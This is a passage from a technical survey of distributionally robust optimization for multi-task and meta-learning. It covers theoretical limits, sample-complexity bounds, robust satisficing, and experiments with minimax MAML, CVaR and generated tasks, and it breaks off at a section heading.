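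The bound supports this only while the ρ² term is negligible, because that term does not contain m. If we ignore the last term and take C₁√d = 1, N = 100 and a tolerable increase of 0.1, the bound guarantees a radius of 0.64 for m = 64, 0.92 for m = 256 and 1.14 for m = 1,024, but never more than 1.41, however large m is.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the √(d/m) scaling. The authors checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but this shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. By their first lemma, the optimal model performs *ridge regression*, which fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero. The ridge formula does not contain m, so two models of different sizes that both reach this optimum make the same predictions and are equally robust.

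For long prompts, the effect of a shift on ridge regression is easy to calculate. If the weight vectors have a root-mean-square length of b before the shift, the worst increase in expected loss is about

(λ/(N + λ))² × (2bρ + ρ²)

where λ is the strength of the pull towards zero. With λ = b = ρ = 1 and N = 100, the increase is only 0.0003. In this setting, the protection comes from the examples in the prompt.

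The experiments on real language models are mixed. Zhang, Zhang and Liu flipped some of the labels in the prompt and recorded the largest fraction of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, with eight examples, this fraction was 0.44 for the smallest model and 0.51 for the next, whose heads are twice as large. But it was 0.59 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.47 for the 7-billion one, which have the same head size. Across 21 models, the fraction had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered prompts. Label flipping also differs from a shift in tasks, as they acknowledge, so these results provide little support for the √m relation.

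### Tasks outside the pretraining range

Ridge regression works for any weight vector because a Gaussian distribution gives every region of task space some probability. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when pretraining leaves out part of that space. Their tasks were linear functions of ten inputs with weight vectors of length 1, which form a sphere. They pretrained transformers on the vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction and tested them on the whole sphere.

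Below about 120°, the transformers did well only on the kind of tasks they had seen, though from 45° upwards they had partial success on other tasks. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all tasks. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135°. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and the region within 135° about 99%.

The Bayesian predictor in Ma and colleagues' theorem would not have generalised to tasks outside the pretraining range, because it gives them no probability. At best it settles on the nearest task inside the range. The transformers succeeded outside the range because they did not match this predictor, which has the lowest average loss. With short prompts, the specialised transformers did beat ordinary least squares on familiar tasks, because they needed fewer examples to identify the task.

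A developer can also widen the pretraining range while minimising the average loss. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare distributions whose *tails*, the probabilities of extreme tasks, shrink at different rates. At six units from the centre, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has about 360,000 times the density of a standard Gaussian, so a shift towards such tasks is far less drastic after pretraining on the t-distribution. In their theory, heavier tails help the model identify the right task after a shift, but make it generalise worse when pretraining data is limited.

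## Theory: proved limits

DRO adds little if ordinary pretraining already protects against a shift. Applying DRO to a real shift can also produce the same model as before, or one so cautious that it is useless. Theorists have proved several results of this kind, each under assumptions that a developer can sometimes avoid.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied classifiers trained with DRO over single examples, using KL, chi-squared and similar balls. Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which is the average 0-1 loss. They proved that, for this loss, the classifier with the lower error rate on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error rate, as long as the worst case stays below 100%. In that case, DRO and average training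 prefer the same classifier.

The worst-case distribution can only move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the original error rate. In a chi-squared ball of radius 1, an error rate e of up to 50% becomes e + √(e(1 − e)). An error rate of 5% becomes 27% and one of 10% becomes 40%, but the ranking of classifiers by error rate never changes.

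Developers cannot train on the error rate directly because it has no useful gradient, so they minimise a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. DRO does change training with a substitute, but Hu and colleagues show that, for a binary classifier, every stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of average training with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on badly misclassified examples. Under mild conditions, the target is still the most likely label for each input under the training distribution. The steeper loss also makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) addresses this weakness by treating corrupted training data separately from later shifts.

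All this depends on letting the weight of each example change independently. Hu and colleagues' remedy is to reweight whole groups and keep the distribution within each group fixed. Here is an example with two classifiers and a chi-squared ball of radius 1:

| | Error on large group (90% of data) | Error on small group (10%) | Average error | Worst case, reweighting examples | Worst case, reweighting groups |
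|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 29% | 17% |
| Classifier B | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 36% | 9% |

Reweighting groups favours B, but reweighting individual examples favours A, because the worst-case weighting can concentrate on B's errors, which are scattered across the large group. A real shift is unlikely to pick out exactly those examples.

Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball over the class proportions. On the *adult* dataset, the worst-case error was 30.4% with both average training and DRO over examples, and 19.1% with DRO over groups. But DRO over groups raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On *satimage*, it raised the average error from 25.2% to 32.2% without improving the worst case.

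DRO over tasks already has the group structure, since all the examples of a task share one weight. But the same problem can arise between tasks. If the music company records only whether each user is satisfied, the task losses are again 0 or 1. DRO with a CVaR, KL or chi-squared ball over users then ranks representations by the share of dissatisfied users, just as average training on the same score would.

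Duchi and Namkoong describe a more benign case in regression, where DRO and least squares have the same target weights. Suppose that ratings are a linear function of the features plus noise whose distribution is symmetric with a single peak. For any threshold, the true weights are then at least as likely as any others to keep the error below it. Putting more emphasis on large errors therefore cannot favour a different model, and there is no conflict between parts of the data for DRO to resolve.

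### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A large network can often fit every training example. Once all the losses are near zero, so is their worst weighted average, and reweighting the examples barely changes the training loss. But many different networks fit the same data perfectly, and some do much better than others on new examples from a rare group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, reweighting does not help training reach one of these better networks.

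The argument is easiest to see for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Sample weights change the multiples but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, only one parameter setting reachable from the starting point fits all the examples, so every reweighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero converges to that setting.

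Suppose the input (1, 0, 1) has the target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) has the target 0. Training that starts at zero can reach only parameters of the form (a, b, a + b). A perfect fit requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. Giving the second example 99% of the weight changes the path and speed of training but not the parameters it converges to. Zhai and colleagues found that average training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one.

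The result extends to very wide networks, where the difference in predictions shrinks as the width grows. The sample weights must settle at positive values, the learning rate must be small and training must go on indefinitely. With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin, whatever the sample weights.

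Regularisation can restore the influence of the weights, because a penalty for moving away from the starting point prevents a perfect fit. But the penalty must be strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably. If the training loss of the wide network still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised average training by at most order √ε. On the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 left all three methods at the same point, and a penalty of 10 separated them. Developers who use group DRO on large networks tend to regularise strongly.

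Other remedies change the loss. Zhai and colleagues mention losses that demand a wider margin on small groups, and losses with a heavier tail than the logistic loss, for which the final linear classifier does depend on the sample weights. They also recommend starting from a pretrained network, because the model that training produces depends on its initial parameters.

The theorem is less conclusive for representation learning than it may look. A network this wide behaves like a linear model on features fixed from the start of training, so the theory leaves out any effect reweighting could have on them. The theorem also requires enough capacity to fit everything. When the company could store only one number per song, no number served both tempo and vocals listeners perfectly, and DRO did choose a different representation.

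The argument also does not apply to training that passes over the data only once. Each batch is new to the network, so its loss reflects performance on unseen data and normally stays above zero, and the loss weights keep affecting the gradient steps. With many passes over the same data, the argument would apply again. Even in a single pass, the remaining loss may be pure noise, and reweighting matters only while the network is too small to serve all the tasks or has not yet seen enough of some of them.

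### The number of examples that robustness requires

Protection against rare cases requires data on rare cases. Duchi and Namkoong measure the cost for a family of ambiguity sets with a parameter k > 1, where k = 2 is the chi-squared ball and a smaller k allows rare cases to grow more. If losses are bounded, the excess worst-case loss after n draws falls in proportion to

n^(−1/max(2, k/(k − 1)))

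up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate for every data distribution.

| k | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |

To see why, suppose the loss is 1 in one case out of a thousand and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.001. At a radius of 0.5 on Duchi and Namkoong's scale, the worst expected loss is about 0.03 for k = 2 and 0.06 for k = 1.5. But a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and the developer would then estimate a worst case of zero. For DRO over tasks, n is the number of tasks, which is often far below 1,000.

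These rates are for the least favourable data distribution. For any one distribution, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error in the learned parameters falls at the usual rate of 1/√n if the problem is smooth and has a unique solution. The chi-squared ball and CVaR, which is the limit for large k, keep the 1/√n rate even in the least favourable case, but with larger constants.

Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound does not cover some very simple models, such as classifiers that label the points in an interval as positive. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, prove a bound that does, but with a slower rate of n^(−(k − 1)/(2k)), or n^(−1/4) for the chi-squared ball. Since this is an upper bound, the true rate may be faster. They also bound the DRO solution's average loss on the original distribution. With unlimited data, losses between 0 and 1, k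 = 2 and a radius of 0.5, it is at most √2 times the square root of the lowest attainable average loss. If the lowest attainable average loss is 0.01, the bound allows the DRO solution's to be as high as 0.14.

Group DRO has a different drawback, since the learner needs data from every group. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), among others, have analysed this requirement. Suppose a single classifier must come within ε of the lowest possible worst-case error over m distributions, and let d be the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs about (d + m)/ε² examples in total, ignoring factors that grow very slowly. With d = 1,000, m = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is about 105,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for a single distribution and 5 million for learning all 50 separately.

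The learner needs so few examples because it decides during training which distribution to sample next. In the analysis of *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), the number of examples depends on the sum of the highest weights that the distributions reach during training. Only a few distributions can reach a high weight, so the sum grows very slowly with m. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) examines how the number of examples depends on the number of rounds in which the learner can make these decisions. A developer with a fixed dataset cannot ask for more examples of the task that turns out to be hardest. The result also concerns one classifier for all distributions, whereas a shared representation needs additional examples to fit each task's head. Sampling more from the worst distribution also does not help if that distribution is merely noisy. *Taking a Moment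 for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a faster way to minimise the largest regret under squared loss.

### Robust satisficing and the price of a larger radius

The bounds so far concern the worst case within the ambiguity set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the excess loss on the particular distribution that arrives later. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the training distribution, and suppose that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Apart from sampling error and a term that is the same for all methods, the bounds are

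- average training: L × D
- DRO with radius r: L × max(D − r, 0) + penalty
- robust satisficing: fragility × D + ε.

The DRO penalty is the most that the expected loss of the best model for the training distribution can rise within the ball. A larger radius leaves less of the shift uncovered but increases the penalty. The penalty is at most L × r, so DRO's bound is no worse than that of average training as long as r does not exceed D. Raising r beyond D can only worsen the bound.

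*Robust satisficing* replaces the radius with an acceptable loss. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the amount by which the training loss may exceed its lowest attainable value. The method then looks for the model with the lowest *fragility*, which is the largest rise in expected loss above the acceptable level per unit of distance from the training distribution. This fragility is never greater than L, and a higher tolerance can reduce it.

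Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing on a very small linear problem. The model multiplies an input z by a number x between 0 and 1 and should output 1, so the loss is |1 − xz|. In training, z is always 1. The worst expected loss under DRO is 1 − x(1 − r), so DRO chooses x = 1 if r is below 1 and x = 0 if r is above 1. Robust satisficing chooses x = 1 − ε.

| Method | x | Loss if z stays at 1 | Loss if z becomes 3 | Loss if z becomes −1 |
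|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training, or DRO with r < 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Robust satisficing, ε = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| DRO, r > 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this problem, DRO either changes nothing or ignores the input altogether. Robust satisficing offers choices in between, but has a loss of 0.6 if no shift occurs.

### Shifts that the ambiguity set leaves out

The same example shows that a guarantee may be of little use outside its ambiguity set. With r = 0.5, DRO guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.5 within the ball, but the loss is 2 at z = 3 and z = −1, which both lie at a distance of 2.

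Making the set large enough to include them leads to x = 0, and representations have a similar problem. Suppose that songs have three uncorrelated features with variance 1, and that the company can store one number per song. A new listener's ratings may be any combination of the features, scaled to have variance 1. As in Uzan and Weinberger's game, whatever number the company stores, some possible listener's ratings are uncorrelated with it, so the worst regret is 1, the same as for storing nothing. With such a broad class of tasks, the company can't use worst-case regret to choose a useful representation over an empty one.

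Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, work out what a developer must know to do better. They consider a head fitted on one domain, such as photographs, and used on another, such as sketches. The best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain, and every domain requires the same set of predictions. They assume unlimited labelled data from the first domain and judge each representation by the worst of the heads that fit this data best. Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal exactly when

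- some head on it predicts as well as possible in all domains at once, and
- the same feature values occur in every domain.

Suppose the company fits a head for a tempo listener on studio recordings and then uses it on live ones. If the representation contains tempo and a marker for live recordings, a head can fit the studio data perfectly and still make any prediction when the marker is on. Removing the marker solves the problem if the same tempos occur in both kinds of recording, even if they are not equally common. A constant representation also takes the same values in both kinds of recording, but no head can recover tempo from it.

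A company that has only studio recordings cannot tell which features it needs to remove. Ruan and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" result for this case. If a representation is chosen from the first domain alone, then for every later domain outside the range of the first where it beats a constant representation, there are many where it does worse. This also applies to DRO if its ambiguity set comes only from the first domain. But the result counts all possible later domains, and a developer may have good reason to expect some more than others.

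Ruan and colleagues show that unlabelled examples from all the domains can supply the missing information if each comes with a second version that preserves what the tasks need without revealing the domain. Image captions come close to this, since a photograph and a sketch of a dog may have similar captions, whereas a rotated sketch still looks like a sketch. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training with captions helps to explain the robustness of CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. This protects only tasks whose answers the captions preserve, so a brief caption of a chest X-ray would not be enough for a task that depends on fine detail.

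### Choosing a radius without future data

A developer with no data from the future may still know something about the size or direction of the shift. When past shifts suggest a likely size but no direction, Li and colleagues set the DRO radius to that size. They give robust satisficing the same information by setting its acceptable loss to the ordinary model's worst loss within that radius. Their bounds then favour DRO, because the later distribution lies within its radius.

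If the developer knows the direction of the shift but not its size, they construct a plausible later distribution and set the radius to its distance from the training data. The acceptable loss for robust satisficing is the ordinary model's loss on that distribution. Robust satisficing has the better bound if the guessed distance is much too small. For example, if its fragility is half of L, its bound is certain to be better once the true distance is at least twice the guess. If the guess is correct or too large, the bounds do not show which method is better. The bounds are upper limits on loss, so the method with the better bound may still have the higher loss.

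Duchi and Namkoong's heuristic of tuning on data from an unusual group can work even if a different group later becomes more common. They simulated regression problems with a continuous range of groups, in which groups near one end were rare and the group at that end never appeared in training. They used 100 examples from a group halfway along the range to choose the ambiguity set. The resulting model did well on the missing group and lost little average performance. However, the halfway group lay in the direction of the missing one, so the extra examples indicated which way the shift would go.

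Without any such group, a developer can decide how much average performance to give up. Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate the average loss and its spread across groups, and raising the radius as long as the reduction in spread seems worth the increase in average loss. In the earlier choice between representations A and B, B raised the average loss by 0.12. A developer who will accept an increase of at most 0.05 would therefore keep A whatever the radius. One who will accept 0.12 needs to judge how common task 3 could become, but doesn't need a precise radius.

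## Experiments in few-shot and multi-task learning

How much average performance a developer gives up for robustness depends on how much reducing the loss on some tasks raises it on others, which theory does not settle. In the most direct tests, researchers train the same model twice, once to minimise the average loss across tasks and once to minimise the loss on the worst task. They then compare the two versions on tasks whose proportions or parameters differ from those in training. Most such experiments date from 2012 to 2024 and use very small models. Tasks compete most for the shared representation in small models, so these tests should, if anything, favour DRO.

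### Two opposed groups of tasks

Mehta and colleagues built an extreme case from their split of 50 tasks of one type and 5 of another. Each task is to predict a number from ten inputs with a linear rule. The weights for the 50 common tasks lie close to a vector μ of length 5, and those for the five rare tasks lie close to −2μ. The model gives each task a shared vector plus its own correction of length at most 2. The two groups are about 15 apart, so no shared vector can suit both.

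A rough calculation that ignores noise and sampling error gives the expected losses. Average training places the shared vector at a distance of 3 from μ, which gives a loss of 1 on the common tasks and 100 on the rare ones, with a mean of 10. Minimax training places the vector halfway between the groups, where every task has a loss of about 30, so the worst loss falls by about 70% but the mean loss roughly triples.

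The experiment used only five training examples per task. Over 100 repetitions, minimax training lowered the maximum test loss and raised the mean test loss. When Mehta and colleagues made the tasks within each group more varied, the advantage on the worst task shrank, while the increase in the mean loss stayed roughly the same. Results for newly drawn tasks were within 7% of those for the training tasks. The new tasks came from the same two groups, so the only distribution shift in this experiment is the hypothetical one that puts all the weight on the worst task.

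Results on real data were mixed. In a dataset from the Inner London Education Authority, each school is a task and the model predicts its students' test scores. Minimax training had a lower maximum error than average training when the school-specific corrections could be large and the shared part was moderately flexible. Mehta and colleagues suspect that this came from early stopping. Once the worst training loss cannot fall any further, fitting the other schools more closely does not improve the objective, and this limits overfitting. A developer could also limit overfitting without DRO.

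Two relaxed versions, which have the same form as CVaR with α at roughly 0.1 and 0.2, beat average training on the worst school in almost every setting. They were also competitive on the mean, though average training had the best mean when the shared part was very flexible.

In another dataset, 189 people rated the same 20 computers on a scale from 0 to 10. For each person, the model learned from 16 ratings and predicted the other four. Average training had the lowest maximum error and the lowest mean error for people in the training data. For people left out of training, minimax had a lower maximum error, but average training had a lower mean error in almost every setting. With 16 ratings and 13 features per person, the person with the highest training loss may often have been an erratic rater, whom no training objective could help.

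The last experiment used a tournament of 45 classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, with each classifier telling two digits apart. One bad classifier can make the final answer wrong, so the worst task matters even when the only goal is average accuracy. Minimax training led to fewer errors than training for average performance when the model had limited capacity, and its results were competitive at every capacity.

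### From the average to the maximum in MAML

*Model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) looks for a good set of starting parameters w for a network. When the network meets a new problem, it takes a gradient step on the few examples available:

w′ = w − step size × gradient of the loss on those examples

As in other meta-learning methods, training then adjusts w to lower the loss of w′ on other examples of the same problem. MAML minimises the average of these losses over all training problems. Collins and colleagues group the problems into tasks and instead minimise the highest average loss of any task, using the projected-gradient update for the task weights.

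The first experiment uses the sine waves described earlier, where each task is a narrow range of amplitudes. The network sees five or ten points on a wave and must predict the rest of the curve. Waves with amplitudes above 1.05 make up 5 of the 100 training tasks but 395 of the 490 test tasks.

| Points seen | Training | Mean squared error, average task | Mean squared error, worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
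| 5 | Average (MAML) | 1.02 | 3.89 |
| 5 | Worst task | 1.09 | 2.82 |
| 10 | Average (MAML) | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| 10 | Worst task | 0.77 | 1.68 |

For comparison, always predicting zero would give an average error of about 4.25 across tasks and an error of 12.5 on the hardest task. With five points, training for the worst task reduced the worst error by 28% and raised the average error by 7%. With ten points, it reduced the worst error by 35% and raised the average error by 17%.

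The worst-task figures are imprecise. Collins and colleagues spread 5,000 test problems over 490 tasks, about ten per task, and the highest of 490 noisy averages tends to overstate the true maximum. In the five-shot setting, the 95% intervals for the two methods' worst-task errors overlap slightly. The standard deviation across tasks is more reliable because it uses every task, and it fell from 0.88 to 0.43.

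The average error is higher because the objective counts only the largest task error, so there is no reward for making an easy task any better than the hardest one, as a conference reviewer of the paper by Collins and colleagues pointed out. Another reviewer, concerned about impossibly hard tasks, called the objective "brittle", but even the hardest sine waves are learnable.

### Unequal sampling

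The second experiment uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each problem the network sees one or five examples of several characters from a single alphabet and must then recognise new examples of the same characters. Collins and colleagues trained on 25 alphabets and tested on those and on 20 new ones. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy of MAML first and then that of training for the worst alphabet:

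| Characters, examples of each | Worst training alphabet | Average over new alphabets | Worst new alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, one | 82.4% → 95.0% | 93.5% → 93.1% | 82.5% → 85.3% |
| 20, one | 33.9% → 82.4% | 67.6% → 74.3% | 49.7% → 58.4% |
| 20, five | 50.3% → 94.6% | 80.0% → 87.6% | 67.9% → 78.2% |

The gains with 20 characters are very large, even for the average over new alphabets, where MAML might be expected to do better. The final review of Collins and colleagues' paper listed this among the main concerns and asked for an explanation.

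The most likely explanation is that the two methods sampled alphabets differently. MAML drew each alphabet in proportion to the number of different problems it can supply, while the robust version drew all alphabets equally often. An alphabet with 40 characters supplies 4.6 times as many five-character problems as one with 30, and about 4,600 times as many 20-character problems. MAML therefore minimised roughly the average over the few largest alphabets, and it scored higher on that average, with 99.2% against the robust version's 92.2%.

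A reviewer suggested comparing the method with ordinary training that gives every task the same weight. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the worst-case objective and how much from balancing the data. Results on the five-character problems, where the imbalance is much milder, suggest that balancing accounted for much of the gain. On those problems, the average over new alphabets fell slightly, and the worst new alphabet gained only about three points. With ten characters and one example of each, the average fell from 85.9% to 83.6%.

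Reviewers also complained that sine waves and handwritten characters are artificial, and Collins and colleagues added a test on mini-ImageNet, which contains photographs from 100 classes. They divided 64 classes at random into eight training groups of 6 to 10 classes, and the other 36 into four test groups of nine. In each problem, the network sees one photograph from each of five classes in a group and must classify new photographs from those five classes.

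The same imbalance appears here, since a group of ten classes supplies 252 sets of five and a group of six supplies only 6. The groups are random, so apart from size they differ only by chance. The test groups are all the same size, so a robust method has few differences between them to reduce. The final review also noted that using eight training tasks and four test tasks departed from the standard set-up.

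### Training on the worst part of each batch

Wang, Lv and colleagues ran the same experiments with their CVaR method, which trains only on the worst tasks in each batch. In the notation used here, they set α to 0.3 for sine waves and 0.5 for images. The threshold that separates the worst tasks from the rest is estimated from a single batch, so it can be quite inaccurate.

A refinement in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* estimates the threshold more smoothly. It places a small bell curve around each loss in the batch, adds the curves up and reads the threshold from the result. The mini-ImageNet accuracies for all these methods are:

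| Training | Training groups, average | Training groups, worst | New groups, average | New groups, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (MAML) | 70.1% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Worst task | 63.2% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Exponential weights | 67.0% | 56.6% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| CVaR | 70.2% | 63.4% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| CVaR, smoothed threshold | 70.4% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 47.2% |

CVaR raised accuracy on the worst training group by 15 points without lowering the average. On new groups, it raised both worst-group and average accuracy by about 2.5 points. The smoothed threshold added half a point to the average over new groups and almost nothing to the worst group. The 2024 paper attributes this to the small batches, which leave too few losses for a better estimate.

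CVaR beat worst-task training on the worst training group, which is odd because worst-task training is meant to protect that group. Worst-task training may have stopped short of its optimum, or its solution may have generalised less well to new problems from the same classes. CVaR also had an advantage in data, because at α = 0.5 it discards half of each batch and so must evaluate twice as many tasks to train on the same number. The 2024 paper acknowledges the extra memory and time this takes. A fairer comparison would also train MAML on the larger batches.

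On sine waves, CVaR also reduced the average error, to 0.89 with five points and 0.54 with ten. Average training was at a disadvantage because it minimised the average error over a training mix with few large waves, whereas most of the test waves were large. A robust method can therefore achieve a lower average error than average training when the task distribution shifts towards the tasks that the robust method emphasises.

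CVaR's worst error was 2.91 with five points and 1.70 with ten. Wang, Lv and colleagues list the five-point worst error for worst-task training as 2.28, but the original paper gives 2.82. Their other average and worst errors match the original, so someone probably swapped two digits. With the original figure, CVaR's worst error is within 0.1 of worst-task training's and its average error is clearly lower, which makes CVaR the more attractive choice for this problem.

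The Omniglot results are less favourable to CVaR. With 20 characters and one example of each, CVaR raised average accuracy on new alphabets from 67.6% to 74.6%, about the same as worst-task training. But accuracy on the worst new alphabet rose only from 49.7% to 51.0%, compared with 58.4% for worst-task training. On the worst training alphabet, CVaR reached 57.9% and worst-task training 82.4%. Averaging over half of the tasks evidently gave the very worst ones too little weight.

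Wang, Lv and colleagues also varied α on sine waves. As α decreased, the average and tail errors moved towards those of worst-task training. With α of 0.2 or more, CVaR mostly had a lower average error than both MAML and worst-task training. Increasing the batch size first lowered the average error, as one would expect from a better threshold, but raised it again beyond a certain size.

The 2024 paper adds tests in which a simulated robot must navigate to a target. The average return (higher is better) rose from −21.1 with MAML to −19.2 with the smoothed version of CVaR. Over the worst half of the targets, it rose only from −29.2 to −28.4. The reported variation between runs was about 1, so this second gain could easily be noise.

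Another test in the paper used CLIP, a pretrained image model, with MaPLe, which adapts it by learning short prompts. Adding CVaR raised both average and tail accuracy on 150 unseen image tasks. This suggests that the approach can work on larger networks, though most of CLIP's ability comes from its original training.

### Generating harder tasks

Reweighting known tasks cannot supply a task that is missing from the training set. Wang, Qu and colleagues train a second network to generate difficult tasks instead. They describe each task by a few numbers, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine wave, and then repeat these steps:

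1. Draw some of these numbers from an initial distribution, for example a uniform one.
2. Pass them through the generator, which changes them and so changes how often each kind of task occurs.
3. Train the MAML network on the resulting tasks.
4. Adjust the generator to produce tasks with higher losses, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial distribution.

The generator is a *normalising flow*, a network in which every step is reversible. This makes it possible to calculate the exact probability density of the tasks it produces.

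The penalty is the KL divergence Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which reverses the direction of the Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) used in the KL ball described earlier. It becomes infinite if a known task is dropped, but it allows new tasks. For example, moving a fifth of the probability to an entirely new task gives a penalty of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

Wang, Qu and colleagues tested every method on the initial distribution and on the tasks that their generator produced at the end of training. The errors for sine waves with five points and a uniform initial distribution were:

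| Training | Initial tasks, average | Initial tasks, worst half | Generated tasks, average | Generated tasks, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (MAML) | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 | 0.883 |
| Worst task | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 | 0.879 |
| CVaR | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| Generated tasks | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 | 0.671 |

The winning method's large advantage on generated tasks comes from an unfair comparison. The generator that produced the test tasks had also supplied that method's training tasks, whereas the other methods had never trained on that distribution. The winning method even had a lower error on the supposedly harder generated tasks than on the initial ones. The shift raised MAML's average error by only 2%.

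The results on the initial tasks are more informative because every method had access to that distribution. Training on generated tasks gave an average error 8% lower than MAML's and 4% lower than CVaR's. Since there was no shift to protect against, the improvement probably came from the generator acting as a curriculum that used more training steps on difficult waves. Wang, Qu and colleagues themselves describe this as a form of curriculum learning. The generator concentrated on amplitudes between 3 and 5, and they warn that it could still miss other difficult combinations.

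They also trained networks to predict the motion of simulated pendulums of different masses and lengths from ten observed movements. The differences were smaller there. On generated tasks, the average error was 0.660, compared with 0.672 for MAML, and the average over the worst half was 0.778, compared with 0.845. When the initial distribution was normal instead of uniform, CVaR did slightly better on the initial pendulum tasks, with an average error of 0.574 compared with 0.586.

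### Choosing the radius after the shift

All these methods fix the strength of the protection before training. Ajay and colleagues instead train one robot controller for each of several radii and choose among them once the new tasks arrive. To produce tasks beyond the training range, they first train a model that compresses each task into a short code and can decode it again. An adversary then shifts the distribution of codes within the KL radius for that controller. In one example, the training targets lay inside a circle, and the model generated more targets outside it as the radius grew. For shifts within the training range, the adversary only reweights the training tasks.

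The new task distribution is unknown but fixed throughout the test. The system has 250 trials, each several episodes long, to find the best controller. It uses *Thompson sampling*, which tries all the options at first and increasingly favours those that have done well.

Ajay and colleagues tested their adaptive method on four simulated problems: walking on four legs to a hidden target, steering in wind, finding an object with a gripper and pushing a block. The test distributions moved step by step towards more distant targets or different wind speeds, both inside and outside the training range. The baselines were three standard meta-reinforcement-learning methods, which also had 250 trials on the new distribution for fine-tuning. The adaptive method matched or beat them on every test distribution, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. It also performed no worse on the training distribution.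 The results are average returns for each distribution, so they do not measure performance on the worst individual task.

Comparing controllers separates the effect of choosing the radius at test time from the effects of the rest of the method. A controller fixed at the largest radius did worse when the shift was small, and choosing at test time worked better than fixing a medium radius in advance. These results support the theoretical point that a radius can be too large as well as too small, which Ajay and colleagues also prove for a simplified problem.

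The music company could do the same by keeping several versions of its representation and testing them on the first few hundred new users. But it would have to train and store every version, and the new users would have to remain similar for long enough to make the choice worthwhile. A single new user with unusual taste would gain little, because the company would be choosing the version that works best for the new users as a whole.

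### New tasks and better features

Most of these experiments change the proportions or parameters of tasks within one family, such as the amplitude of a sine wave or the distance a robot must walk to a target. The new alphabets and photograph classes go further, but the network still solves the same type of problem with the same number of examples. A shift from recognising characters to counting their strokes would be a much harder test of a representation. The positive results are therefore evidence about variation within a family, and provide little evidence of how well worst-case training would work for a new kind of task.

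The MAML experiments also do not show whether the representation improved. The gradient step can change every layer, so a lower error may come from better features or only from a better starting point. On sine waves, a network whose output responds more strongly to the gradient step could reach an amplitude of 5 sooner without better features. A researcher could separate the two explanations by freezing the lower layers after meta-training and fitting a new final layer on plenty of data from each task, but none of the comparisons above does this.

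The test on new people in the computer-rating data comes closest to testing the shared representation itself. The model builds every person's predictor from the same few directions in the space of computer features, and for a new person it keeps those directions and fits only a new predictor. Minimax training gave a lower maximum error for new people, which suggests that it found directions that suited unusual people better. However, the model is linear and takes only 13 yes-or-no features as input, so the result is weak evidence about the representations that deep networks learn.

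## Experiments on subpopulation shift and on what changes in the features

To test whether worst-case training gives image and text classifiers a better representation, several teams froze the representation after training and fitted a new head on it. Their experiments concern *subpopulation shift*, in which a single task's data fall into groups whose proportions change between training and later use.

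All the groups share one head, so a robust method can help a neglected group by changing either the representation or the head. When each task has its own head, changing the head does not help in this way, because the best head for a task does not depend on how common the task is. A rise in worst-group accuracy therefore suggests a similar benefit for tasks only if it comes from better features.

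### Waterbirds and regularisation

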